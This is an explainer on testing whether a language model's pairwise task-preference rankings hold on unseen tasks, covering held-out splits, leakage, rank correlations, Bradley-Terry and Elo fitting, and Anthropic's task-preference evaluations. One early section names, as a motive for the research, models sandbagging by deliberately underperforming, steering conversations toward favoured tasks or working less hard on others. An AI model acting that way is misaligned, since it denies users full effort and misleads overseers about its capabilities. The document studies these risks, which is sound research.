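# Testing whether a language model's task rankings hold on unseen tasks

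## What a task ranking is and what reproducing it could mean

A task ranking orders tasks by how readily one language model chooses them. Researchers show the model two tasks at a time, ask which it would rather do, and repeat this with other pairs until they can rank the tasks from its answers. Anthropic has reported choices of this kind for its Claude models, and academic groups now collect them from many companies' models. The ranking covers only the tasks on the researchers' list, and showing that it holds for other tasks takes separate evidence.

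### From one choice to an ordering

Suppose a model has to choose between two tasks. Task A is to put forty words into alphabetical order, and task B is to write one-sentence metaphors for ten abstract nouns. As in *Social Priors* (2026), the prompt might begin "Pick one task to complete" and tell the model to give a letter on the first line and then do the task it picked. If the model answers B and writes the metaphors, it has made one pairwise choice.

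A single choice is weak evidence. The model may have picked B because of the metaphors, because B came second, or because its answers vary from run to run (a model usually picks its words partly at random). Researchers therefore ask about a pair more than once and counterbalance it, which means showing it in both orders so that position favours neither task on average. *Social Priors* used a pool of 60 core tasks, half creative and half tedious, and ran every pair in both orders.

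The table counts a model's choices among four tasks, using invented numbers. Each of the six possible pairs appears ten times, five times in each order, and each cell shows how often the model chose the task on the left.

| Task | against metaphors | against explanation | against recommendation | against sorting | Total, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write metaphors | – | 6 | 8 | 9 | 23 |
| Explain a concept | 4 | – | 7 | 9 | 20 |
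| Recommend a product | 2 | 3 | – | 6 | 11 |
| Sort words | 1 | 1 | 4 | – | 6 |

The totals give the ranking: metaphors, explanation, recommendation, sorting.

Counting how often the model chooses each task works when every task is compared with every other equally often, but this soon requires too many comparisons as the list grows. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) used 6,000 tasks, which make almost 18 million pairs. For long lists, researchers ask the model about a fraction of the pairs and fit a utility score to each task, a number chosen so that the differences between scores predict the model's choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did the same for states of the world rather than tasks.

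Either method produces an ordering from almost any set of answers, including contradictory ones. A model may choose metaphors over explanation, explanation over sorting, and sorting over metaphors, and either method will still rank one of them first. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such contradictions in seven models' choices between jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes. In nearly every combination of model and item set, the contradictions were too regular to be explained by random noise around a single ordering. Their items were not tasks, but a task ranking also summarizes choices and can fit them badly.

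### Why anyone needs the ranking to reach further

One reason to test whether a ranking holds on unseen tasks comes from AI welfare research, which studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Gilg and colleagues write that for things to go well or badly for a system, it seems to need broadly consistent preferences. A ranking that stopped holding with each new batch of tasks would count against such consistency.

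The other motive is to predict how a model will behave. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with favourite tasks might steer conversations towards them, or work less hard on other tasks. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is concerned more specifically with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. It argues that a model cannot sandbag strategically in pursuit of its own goals unless its preferences influence its behaviour.

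Both motives require a ranking that also holds for unlisted tasks, because users bring tasks that no researcher thought of. An order that holds only among 60 or 200 listed tasks would be of little use in predicting what a model does with unlisted ones.

An unseen task is one whose comparisons were not used to fit the ranking or the rule that predicts it, so it has no earlier rank to reproduce in the literal sense. Suppose a researcher ranks 200 tasks in March, then adds the task of planning a week of meals for someone with diabetes in April. The new task has no March rank to compare with its April rank. The researcher can instead commit to a prediction about the task before asking the model to choose, then compare that prediction with the model's choices.

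### Four claims

"The ranking replicates" can therefore mean any of four things:

1. The same tasks come out in the same order when the researcher asks again.
2. The ranking predicts held-out comparisons, meaning pairs that the researcher left out of the fit although both tasks appear in other pairs.
3. Kinds of task keep their order in a fresh sample of tasks.
4. Single unseen tasks fall where a rule fitted on other tasks puts them.

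Only claims 3 and 4 concern unseen tasks. Success on claim 1 or 2 is easy to mistake for evidence about unseen tasks, partly because of the terms used. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which ranks films by models' choices, tests repetition and held-out comparisons separately. For repetition, it compares the rankings from five independent runs and requires an average rank correlation above 0.80. For held-out comparisons, it divides the pairs into five parts, fits the scores on four, predicts the choices in the remaining part, and repeats this until it has predicted every part. The study describes this as predicting "unseen comparisons". Each comparison is new to the fit, but both films already have scores from their other pairings, so the study predicts the choice by checking which score is higher.

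That kind of prediction can be very accurate. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings for seven models in four domains, such as public policies and lives saved in different countries. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case. These percentages measure how well one ordering summarises choices among the listed outcomes. The method gives no score to an outcome missing from the list, so it makes no predictions about that outcome.

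Wang and colleagues provide an example of a first sample for testing a claim about kinds of task. They sorted 180 questions from Quora into nine categories of 20, including explaining a concept, troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgement. They added a tenth category of 20 synthetic "leisure" questions, designed to elicit the kind of text models produce when they can write freely. Each of 20 models then chose between two questions in 900 pairs and had to answer the one it picked. Nearly every model ranked leisure questions first, and all 20 ranked recommendations and ethical judgements low.

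A test of claim 3 would draw 20 different questions for each category and check whether the categories came out in the same order. The study's screened pool of more than 34,000 questions could supply them. The study also reports a median rank correlation of about 0.79 between the category orders of different models. That correlation measures agreement between models on the same questions, so it does not show whether one model's order would hold on different questions.

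Claim 4 is the most demanding. It requires a rule that predicts a task's position in the ranking from something other than the model's choices about that task. The rule could use the task's kind, its wording, or the model's internal state while reading it. Gilg and colleagues used the internal state. They fitted a linear probe (a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network) to the utility scores of 4,000 tasks, then applied it to separate tasks whose scores came from an independent run. Predicted and measured scores correlated at about 0.87 for Google's Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. When they left a whole topic, such as mathematics or fiction, out of the fitting and predicted the scores of its tasks, the correlations fell to about 0.83 and 0.87. Unseen tasks therefore differ in how strongly they test a rule. A new algebra problem is a weaker test of a rule fitted to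 hundreds of algebra problems than of one fitted without any.

One of claims 3 and 4 can also be true without the other. The score of a kind is an average over many tasks, so it is steadier than the scores of individual tasks. A model might reliably favour explanation tasks over recommendation tasks on average, while its choices among individual explanation tasks follow no rule that anyone could find.

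### Five kinds of task, ranked twice

Kendall's tau is a common measure of how well two orders agree. It is a rank correlation computed by counting pairs. The following orders are invented, with category names in the style of Wang and colleagues.

| Position | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explaining a concept | Explaining a concept |
| 2 | Troubleshooting | Looking up a fact |
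| 3 | Looking up a fact | Troubleshooting |
| 4 | Recommending a product | Recommending a product |
| 5 | Judging an ethical question | Judging an ethical question |

The two samples share no tasks. Five kinds make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. Nine of them stand in the same order both times (explaining a concept is above recommending a product in each sample, for instance), and one pair, troubleshooting and looking up a fact, has changed places. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the number of all pairs:

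tau = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8

Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Swapping two neighbours in otherwise identical orders lowers tau only slightly, but swapping the top and bottom kinds flips seven of the ten pairs and gives a tau of (3 − 7) / 10 = −0.4.

Tau doesn't measure how far apart the kinds' scores were. If the model had chosen troubleshooting 61% of the time and looking up a fact 60% of the time in the first sample (invented figures again), the swap would mean very little, because the two were nearly tied. If the figures had been 75% and 45%, the same swap would be a real failure of the ranking. Tau is 0.8 in both cases, so the scores should be reported with it.

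Different measures of agreement also use different scales, so a 0.8 in one study and a 0.9 in another may describe the same amount of disagreement. Spearman's rho, another rank correlation and the one most of the studies above report, is calculated from the squared differences between positions. For these two columns it is 0.9. The figures from Gilg and colleagues are correlations between the scores themselves rather than between positions.

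### Reliability, elicitation format and negative controls

Reliability is the correlation between rankings from two independent measurements of the same tasks. It belongs to claim 1, but the other claims depend on it, because if a ranking changes when the same tasks are measured again, a rule for unseen tasks has no stable ranking to predict. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, borrow a distinction from psychological testing between test-retest reliability, which is agreement when the same question is asked again, and parallel-forms reliability, which is agreement between different versions of a question that should measure the same thing. Slama and colleagues give an example of parallel-forms reliability. They ranked 36 possible donation recipients once from pairwise choices and once by asking for the whole list in order, and the two rankings correlated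 at 0.91 or 0.92 in all five models.

The versions differ in elicitation format, which is everything about the question except the tasks: wording, labels, order, type of response, and settings such as how much randomness the model's output has. Some format changes affect rankings more than others. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had the model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rank 15 countries on various traits. Rewording the prompt barely changed the order (average rank correlation 0.985), while moving the question to a different deployment context lowered the average to 0.924. These figures come from one model ranking countries, so they are not a basis for predicting how stable task rankings would be. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) finds that the way of asking also affects the measured gap between the values a model endorses and the choices it makes in context.

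High reliability can also arise for bad reasons. If a researcher forgets to counterbalance and always lists the task that comes earlier in the spreadsheet as option A, and the model answers A whatever the tasks are, the ranking will match the order of the spreadsheet. It will repeat perfectly and predict every held-out comparison correctly.

A negative control can catch results like that. It is a run in which the supposed pattern cannot exist, so any pattern found comes from the method. One could shuffle the utility scores at random among the tasks, fit the prediction rule to the shuffled scores, and check that it fails on unseen tasks. If it still appears to succeed, the procedure is leaking answers. Slama and colleagues ran a similar check by asking the models to rank the same recipients alphabetically. The models did so almost perfectly, and the alphabetical order had no correlation with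 the preference order. This is good evidence that the models can follow a ranking instruction and that their preference rankings are not just alphabetical. It is not a strict negative control, because there was a real order to find.

### A pattern of choice and a preference

Everything so far concerns a stable pattern of choice, where the model tends to pick one task over another. In ordinary speech, a preference is often more than that. Someone who prefers the mountains to the sea wants to go to the mountains and will put up with some trouble to get there.

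Most researchers in the field say they use "preference" only in a behavioral sense. Wang and colleagues mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether models have subjective experience. Chawla and colleagues mean only that a model behaves as if its choices came from an ordering of the options.

Experimental evidence also supports keeping the two senses apart. Zhou and Ackerman asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Language-model judges, which could not see the promised outcome, favoured the entries written for high-ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written by models that were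 simply urged to try hard won 76.8% of their comparisons, so the writing had room to improve and the judges could detect the improvement. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiments, concludes that goals and values by definition motivate behaviour, and that paired choices give a model no opportunity to show such motivation.

One reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the sponsor was fictional. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did make the writing worse. That answers only part of the objection, since a model might react to harmful wording because of its training, even if it doesn't believe the sponsor is real. The experiment also ranked outcomes rather than tasks, whereas a model that picks a task and then has to do it is at least acting on its choice.

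Some evidence also points to a mechanism behind task choices. Gilg and colleagues pushed Gemma's internal state along the direction their probe had found, raising one task and lowering the other. Across the range of pushes, how often Gemma chose the raised task went from about 1% to about 99%. The same method produced no comparable swing in Qwen. In Gemma, the push controlled which task the model chose, and Gilg and colleagues decline to infer from this that a model can have experiences that feel good or bad.

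Tests on unseen tasks measure the pattern of a model's choices. A model could pass them all by picking whichever task most resembles the work its training rewarded, which would leave open whether it also wanted to do that work.

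## Assembling the tasks and deciding which to hold out

An unseen task can be nearly a copy of one already used to fit a rule, and success on it then shows very little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the company's tests of the model, lists three top-rated tasks, two of which are very similar. In one, a developer's log parser lets malformed lines through, but only on some days. In the other, a developer's CSV validator rejects malformed rows, but only on certain days of the month. If a researcher fit a rule on the first task and tested it on the second, the second would still count as unseen.

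### Four degrees of novelty

The table takes the log parser as a fitted task and gives four degrees of novelty for a held-out one.

| Held-out task | Example | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase | The log-parser bug, described in other words | The score doesn't depend on the task's exact phrasing |
| A sibling of the same kind | A crash in a photo-editing app | The rule works for kinds of task it was fitted on |
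| A new topic | A week of meals for someone with diabetes, when no fitted task concerns food or health | The rule uses something that tasks share across topics |
| A new source | A message typed by a real user, when a language model wrote every fitted task | The rule doesn't depend on one author's habits |

A paraphrase hardly tests generalisation. It is a second measurement of a task that already has a score, so it belongs with reliability.

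A rule that captures only the model's general preference for debugging can succeed on siblings by placing every debugging task high, even if it doesn't distinguish between them. A better rule also puts the debugging tasks in the right order among themselves. An overall correlation mixes these two kinds of success, so a researcher should also compute the rank correlation within each kind of task, which requires a good number of held-out siblings per kind.

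Topics overlap. If a researcher leaves out health but fits the rule on cooking and human biology, the diabetes meal plan is not very new. The researcher should leave out neighbouring topics together and choose them before seeing any results.

A new source usually changes several things at once, because real requests differ from model-written ones in subject, length and tone. Success there is the most convincing of the four results, but a failure is hard to explain. It helps to include some tasks from the new source on topics that the fit already covered. If the rule fails on those too, unfamiliar topics can't be the whole reason. (Researchers with several sources can also remove each in turn and refit the rule, a method that the section on prediction covers.)

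### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about a held-out task reaches the rule before the test. Near-duplicate tasks are the obvious source. Suppose every task in a pool has one near-duplicate, and a researcher holds out a fifth of the tasks at random. Each held-out task's near-duplicate then has a roughly 80% chance of being among the fitted tasks, so a rule that only copied the score of the most similar fitted task would look like a good predictor.

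Shared templates are harder to spot because they cut across topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 lists three top-rated tasks: a scene for a role-playing game, a graph-colouring problem and a broken pop-up window on a web page. The subjects have little in common, but the game writer is rushing to finish a demo, the student can't reach an adviser until next week, and the web developer has a client demo in the morning. Splitting the tasks by topic would leave time pressure on both sides of the split, so a rule that only rewarded deadlines could succeed on the held-out tasks, even though it couldn't rank tasks that don't mention a deadline. The model may really favour urgent tasks, and writing some tasks both with and without the deadline would show whether it does.

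Splitting the data by comparison leaks the most information. Suppose a pool has 200 tasks, which make 19,900 pairs, with each task in 199 of them. If a researcher holds out a fifth of the pairs at random, about 159 of each task's pairs stay in the fit, so every task gets a score and none is unseen. If the researcher holds out 40 tasks instead, 12,720 pairs are between two fitted tasks, 780 are between two held-out tasks, and 6,400 link a held-out task to a fitted one.

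Those 6,400 linking pairs must stay out of the fit as well. If the model chooses a held-out meal plan over a fitted sorting task, including that choice raises the meal plan's score and lowers the sorting task's. Deleting the meal plan's score afterwards doesn't help, because the sorting task keeps its lower score and the researcher then fits the rule to it. Once the rule is final, the researcher can use the linking pairs to test directly whether the model chooses held-out tasks over fitted ones as often as the rule predicts.

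To split the tasks cleanly, the researcher therefore first records each task's source, its topic and the template or instructions that produced it, then groups tasks that are too alike to separate. Software can propose groups by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), but someone still has to read the borderline cases. Each group goes entirely into either the fitting set or the test set. With a hypothetical 1,000 tasks, a researcher might fit on 600 and hold out 150 siblings of those, 150 tasks from untouched topics and 100 from another source, reporting a separate result for each held-out set.

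A researcher who wants to try several rules should compare them using only the 600 tasks. Picking the rule that does best on the held-out tasks would amount to fitting on them too.

### What to put in the pool

Harmful requests rank at the bottom of these rankings. When Anthropic compared five Claude models, requests for help with revenge, sabotage and similar harms dominated the bottom 20 tasks for every model. A pool with many harmful tasks can therefore give a predictable ranking even if the model ranks the harmless ones inconsistently (see the section on prediction). Researchers should choose the share of harmful tasks deliberately and keep it the same in the fitted and held-out tasks. They should also label the harmful tasks so they can repeat the analysis without them.

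The tasks need to cover the whole range of difficulty. Anthropic found that the models it compared favoured tasks of intermediate difficulty over both very easy and very hard ones. If the pool ran only from easy to intermediate, a model would appear to prefer harder tasks, and a rule fitted on that pool would wrongly rank very hard tasks above intermediate ones.

Harder tasks tend to be longer, so a rule that seems to track difficulty may be tracking length, or the reverse. Short hard tasks, such as proving a theorem stated in one line, and long easy ones, such as counting the names in a two-page letter, help to separate the two.

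Tasks can be synthetic or drawn from real requests. Synthetic tasks are cheap to produce, raise few privacy problems and can match any specification, but they tend to be tidy and self-contained. A real request may consist of a pasted error message and the word "help", or make sense only in light of earlier messages.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a compromise between real and synthetic tasks. A language model wrote the tasks, basing most of them on clusters of real usage from Clio, a tool that analyses conversations while preserving privacy. Anthropic then filtered the tasks for realism. Clio hides clusters below a minimum size, so a pool built this way will probably have too few rare requests. The Quora questions that Wang and colleagues used are closer to natural requests in one respect, because they came from a public site, but people post there to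 ask other people rather than a model.

### Control items to write before the first choice

The items that check the measurement need to be in the task set from the start, so that the model receives them under the same conditions as the other tasks.

Exact duplicate tasks are the easiest to add. The researcher enters the same text twice under different identifiers, and any difference between the two scores is measurement noise. The section on negative controls explains how to use this difference. The duplicated tasks should come from different topics and difficulty levels, because noise may vary across the ranking.

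Paraphrases take more care because rewording can easily make a task longer, politer or slightly harder, and that difference may then cause a change in score. A second person should check that each version asks for the same thing. All versions of a task must stay on the same side of the split, unless the researcher means to test paraphrases as the lowest degree of novelty.

Including an option to do nothing gives the ranking a reference point. Pairwise choices alone show only which tasks the model picks over others, so the bottom task might be one it avoids or just the least attractive of several hundred that it readily does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a pool with several opt-out tasks, including "Do nothing" and "Discontinue this interaction", whose average rating was set as zero. 87.2% of harmful tasks fell below zero, compared with 7.9% of tasks with a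 positive impact, so the model would generally rather opt out than do a harmful task. Wording the opt-out in several ways is safer than relying on one, since a model trained to help users may treat ending a conversation differently from doing nothing.

The same pool included free-choice tasks such as "Do anything you like", which Opus 4 tended to choose over tasks with specific instructions. Anthropic suggests this may indicate that the model values autonomy. The model may also prefer open instructions because they let it produce whatever comes most easily. Distinguishing these explanations would take more tasks, such as one that leaves the subject open but requires long, difficult work.

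Neither kind of item should count towards the score on unseen tasks. A rule fitted on ordinary requests gives no good basis for ranking a two-word instruction to do nothing.

### Anthropic's task-preference evaluations

Anthropic published the Opus 4 evaluation in May 2025. Its synthetic tasks varied in difficulty (easy, medium or hard), expected impact (positive, neutral or negative), topic and type (such as recalling knowledge or creative writing). Opus 4 saw two tasks at a time and had to complete the one it preferred. Over 75 rounds, Anthropic computed Elo ratings, a form of utility score borrowed from chess. A task gains points when the model chooses it and loses points when the model chooses the other task. Apart from the aversion to harm, Opus 4 showed a weak preference for easier tasks and no consistent preference for any topic or type.

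By April 2026, when Anthropic evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, the pool had grown to 3,600 tasks. The usage clusters supplied 3,170 of them, covering coding, writing, analysis and other everyday requests. The other 430, or about 12%, covered outlier topics, including harmful requests and "high-agency" tasks, which let the model explore subjects of its own choosing. Anthropic ran 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, where each round pairs tasks with similar results so far. If every task was compared with one other task per round, the tournament made 90,000 comparisons, about 1.4% of the possible pairs.

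A separate language model then scored every task on seven attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty, agency and urgency. Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty predicted the ratings best. Mythos Preview's ratings correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any earlier model in the comparison. Only its ratings had a statistically significant positive correlation with agency.

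In May 2026, Anthropic added a second method for Opus 4.8. It rewrote 50 of the 3,600 tasks, changing only one property at a time, such as harm, difficulty or the user's apparent competence. It then compared the versions with a fixed set of reference tasks. The slope for a property is the average change in how often the model chose the task over the reference tasks for each extra point of that property. These slopes are better evidence about causes than the correlations from the tournament, where hard tasks may also differ from easy ones in many other ways.

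Anthropic used both methods again for Mythos 5 and, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, at the end of June. The aversion to harm appears in every model. The rest of the profile changes:

| Model | Difficulty | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | Weak preference for easier tasks | Chose free-choice tasks over specific ones |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Strong preference for harder tasks | Favoured tasks that gave it more agency |
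| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Preferred easier tasks overall | Weakest preference for invention and for open-ended output |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Most positive slope of any model tested, with a drop for the hardest tasks | Strongest preference for inventive and beneficial tasks |
| Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Preferred intermediate difficulty | Favoured high-stakes tasks; an insulting tone did not put it off |

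Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 had opposite slopes for difficulty even though they appeared twelve days apart, so a rule fitted to one Claude model may not work for the next. The Opus 4 row is harder to compare with the others because it comes from a different pool with a coarser measure of difficulty. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, also has a section on task preferences.

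Anthropic's task-preference results for the five models in the table include no test on held-out tasks, and only the Mythos Preview results include a test of prompt variations. Anthropic repeated that evaluation with five other framings: a casual rewording that didn't require the model to do the task, a shared queue in which other agents would complete any tasks the model left, and questions about which task seemed most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful. Mythos Preview's ratings under different framings correlated at 0.73 to 0.89, except for the "helpful" framing. Its ranking by helpfulness correlated with its standard ranking at only 0.48.

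The correlations from 0.73 to 0.89 are good evidence that the ranking holds when the question is reworded. Anthropic reads the 0.48 as a sign that what the model wants to do differs from what it considers most helpful. That reading is reasonable, since asking what is helpful is a different question. All of these correlations compare ratings of the same tasks, so they support claim 1, that the same tasks are ranked in the same order again.

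### Why a correlation within the pool is not enough

The attribute scores come close to providing a rule for unseen tasks. The judging model can score any new request for difficulty, harmlessness and the other attributes, and a weighted sum of those scores would predict the request's rating. Anthropic has not reported how accurate such predictions would be, and its correlations cover only tasks that were in the tournament.

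With seven attributes and 3,600 tasks, chance is a minor concern compared with the correlation between attributes within a pool. Judged difficulty correlated with judged novelty at 0.76 and with complexity at 0.83, so the tournament alone can't easily show which of them the model responds to. For example, reconciling two years of receipts for a tax return is demanding but not at all novel. A rule based on difficulty would rank it high and a rule based on novelty would rank it low, even though the two rules might do about equally well on the original pool.

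Findings about a model's internals need the same caution. After looking at the worldbuilding and invented-language tasks that Mythos Preview favoured, Anthropic identified an internal feature that is active on intellectual tasks with several components. Its correlation with the ratings across the pool was 0.47, which is far too high to be chance with so many tasks. But the feature might be responding partly to how one generator phrases its more elaborate requests. Testing it on tasks from another source would show whether it is.

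The rewritten tasks deal with some of this, because they change one property and hold the others steady. Anthropic also gives each slope a 95% bootstrap interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the task families (a family is one original task with its rewritten versions). The interval estimates how much the slope would vary with other families like these. It can't estimate how the slope would change with requests from a different source, and no one used the slopes to predict the model's choices on new families. Researchers could easily add that test by fixing the slopes, rewriting another 50 tasks, and predicting the results before running the comparisons.

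Reusing the pool for a newer model doesn't provide unseen tasks for this test, because every task is also in the new model's tournament. The graph-colouring problem, for example, is among the top-rated tasks for both Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. This overlap makes the two models easier to compare, but it doesn't show how either would rank a task from outside the pool.

In a follow-up experiment on Mythos Preview that went beyond the original tasks, Anthropic tested whether the model favoured invented languages because of the subject or because such tasks are complex and new. The model liked tasks about invented systems of music, mathematics or ecology just as much. When Anthropic reduced the language task to making a simple vocabulary list, the model liked the task much less. This resembles a small test on new topics, and the results could have shown that complexity and novelty were not the reason.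 A full test would need many more tasks, and predictions written down in advance.

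## Eliciting the choices and fitting the ranking

After choosing and splitting the tasks, the researcher has to turn the model's answers into scores. The model can choose between two tasks, rate one task at a time on a scale, or rank a whole list.

| Way of asking | Questions for 200 tasks | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | 19,900 to ask about every pair once | Separates tasks the model likes about equally; contradictions show up | Expensive; option order can decide close pairs |
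| Separate ratings | 200 | A new task needs only one question | Many tasks get the same rating |
| Ordering a list | 1 | Very cheap | Contradictions can't show up; long lists are hard to handle |

Most of the studies described so far use pairwise choice. Asking the model about the same pair repeatedly shows how strongly it favors one task, since picking a task 19 times out of 20 is a much stronger result than picking it 11 times, which is nearly a tie.

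Ratings have an advantage for unseen tasks because the model can rate a held-out task without comparing it with a fitted one, so there are no linking pairs to keep out of the fit. But if a model rates 140 of 200 tasks at 7 or 8 out of 10 (invented numbers), the ratings hardly rank those 140 tasks. Averaging several ratings of each task helps if the model's answers vary.

A ranked list can't contain a cycle, such as the circular choices among metaphors, explanation and sorting in the first section, so it hides any such contradiction. A list of ten tasks also implies a choice for each of 45 pairs, but the model gave only one answer, so counting it as 45 independent choices would greatly overstate the evidence.

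In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) found that lists could be unstable even with four items. They asked five models to order the four possible answers to each of 1,140 exam questions from best to worst, then from worst to best. GPT-4o did best, but its two orders were exact reverses of each other only 44.6% of the time. Removing a wrong answer also changed how the models ordered the remaining three. In pairwise choices, swapping the two options changed the models' answers for 17% to 33% of pairs.

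These models are now old, and exam questions, unlike choices between tasks, have correct answers. Slama and colleagues found much better agreement between lists and pairwise choices when they ranked donation recipients. It seems reasonable to use pairwise choice for the main ranking and check it with one of the formats that need fewer queries.

### Naming a task or starting it

A model can choose a task by naming it or by starting to do it. Naming takes only one letter, so repeating the choice thousands of times takes little compute, and software can easily read the answers. With some models, the researcher can also read the probability of each letter directly. However, naming a task doesn't commit the model to doing it.

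Having the model start a task ties its choice to some work. The researcher shows it both tasks, tells it to do whichever it prefers, and can cut the response off once its choice is clear. Another language model usually has to judge which task it chose, and some responses will fit neither because the model attempts both or asks a question first. Models may also lean towards tasks that are easy to begin.

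In *Social Priors*, the model answers with a letter and then does the task, which provides both kinds of evidence and would reveal a model that names one task and does the other. Dropping the requirement to do the task probably changes a ranking somewhat, but not drastically. Anthropic's casual framing for Mythos Preview dropped this requirement, and the ratings stayed similar.

When the options are states of the world, a model can often choose only by naming one. It can't carry out "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", one of the outcomes Mazeika and colleagues used. They describe their method as eliciting mainly stated preferences, as opposed to revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what someone does.

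### Three scales for the same choices

Suppose a model chooses task A over task B in 16 of 20 trials, ten for each order of presenting the tasks. Its choice rate for A is 80%. A scoring model converts rates like this into differences between utility scores.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each task a score s and assumes that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give 50%. Solving for the difference gives the logarithm of the odds:

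s_A − s_B = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39

The Thurstone model assumes that a task's appeal varies from one trial to the next. It follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model picks whichever task has more appeal on that trial. This gives

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Since 80% of the curve lies below 0.84, the difference between the means is 0.84 if the square root is set to 1. (With both standard deviations at 1, the square root is 1.41 and the difference is 1.19, but the prediction is the same.)

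Elo uses the Bradley-Terry curve on a different scale:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−((R_A − R_B) / 400))

An 80% rate then corresponds to a difference of 400 × log₁₀ 4 = 241 points.

Differences of 1.39, 0.84 and 241 all correspond to the same 80% choice rate. The formulas' predictions for new pairs differ only slightly. If the language model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that it will choose A over C 94% of the time, and Thurstone predicts 95%. Thurstone can also give each task its own σ, which suits tasks that the language model treats erratically but takes more data to estimate.

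Elo as chess organisations traditionally use it also has an updating rule, which processes one result at a time:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of each rating change. If K is 32 and both tasks start at 1,500, A's first win moves it to 1,516 and B to 1,484. The formula now gives A a 55% chance of winning, so another win would add 14.5 points to its rating and a loss would subtract 17.5. If A wins 80% of the time, the gap eventually fluctuates around 241 points.

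The Elo update rule makes the ratings depend on the order of the results, with recent ones counting for more. That suits chess players, whose skill changes, but a task's text stays the same throughout the test. Fitting all the results at once with Bradley-Terry is therefore better, and multiplying the scores by 173.7 converts them to Elo units if those are more convenient.

Sixteen wins in 20 trials leave a lot of uncertainty about the true win rate. Even if the trials are independent, a 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%, or from 59 to 423 Elo points. The trials may not be independent, because the wins could be ten out of ten with the tasks in one order and six out of ten in the other. In a full ranking, each task's comparisons with other tasks narrow the interval.

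If A wins all 20 trials and the researcher fits only this pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry difference is infinite. A task that wins every comparison in the pool causes the same problem. The researcher can add half an imaginary win to each side, which makes the difference for the 20-trial pair ln(20.5 / 0.5) = 3.71, or penalise extreme scores during the fit.

### Which pairs to ask about, and how many

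A comparison is most informative when its result is hard to predict. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information from one trial is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first task wins. An even trial gives 0.25 and a 95–5 trial gives 0.0475, so about five 95–5 trials give as much information as one even trial.

Mazeika and colleagues use this idea to choose pairs. They start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, ask the model about them, and fit the scores. They then pick pairs of outcomes that have similar scores and have each been in few comparisons, ask about a batch of these pairs, refit the scores, and repeat. If too few pairs qualify, they relax the criteria and, as a last resort, add random pairs. They found this gave more accurate scores than random sampling for the same number of questions.

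The random start also links tasks across the pool through comparisons. If a researcher compared coding tasks only with coding tasks and writing tasks only with writing tasks, the data could not show how the two groups rank relative to each other. Comparing only tasks close together in the ranking is nearly as bad, since small errors add up from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest an optional last step, which is to fill in unasked pairs with the fit's confident predictions and fit again. The filled-in answers are not new evidence, so a researcher who uses them should exclude them from the count of comparisons and from any test.

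By default, the method samples 2N log₂ N pairs for N outcomes. For 500 outcomes that is about 9,000 pairs, or 7% of all possible pairs, and each outcome appears in about 36 of them. With 20 answers per pair, the total is roughly 179,000 answers from each model. A pool of 200 tasks would need about 3,060 pairs and 61,000 answers.

The number of comparisons a task needs depends on how finely the ranking has to separate it from others. If a task meets n well-measured opponents of similar appeal, once each, the standard error of its Bradley-Terry score is roughly 2/√n:

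| Comparisons | Standard error | In Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 87 |
| 36 | 0.33 | 58 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 35 |

A difference of 0.50 means the model chooses the higher-ranked task 62% of the time. Sixteen comparisons per task are therefore enough to separate the model's favourites from the tasks it avoids, but they leave much of the order in the middle of the ranking uncertain.

Repeating the same pair is less useful than the formula implies. Two tasks may interact in some odd way, perhaps because both mention a deadline, and asking about them 20 times won't average that effect out. With 36 answers per task, comparing the task with 18 others in both orders will usually give a more accurate score than comparing it with two others 18 times each.

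### When the model refuses

A model shown a harmful task beside a harmless one may choose neither, so the researcher has to decide what to record when that happens. Suppose a harmful task is paired 40 times with ordinary tasks of average appeal. The model refuses to answer 30 times, picks the ordinary task six times, and picks the harmful one four times.

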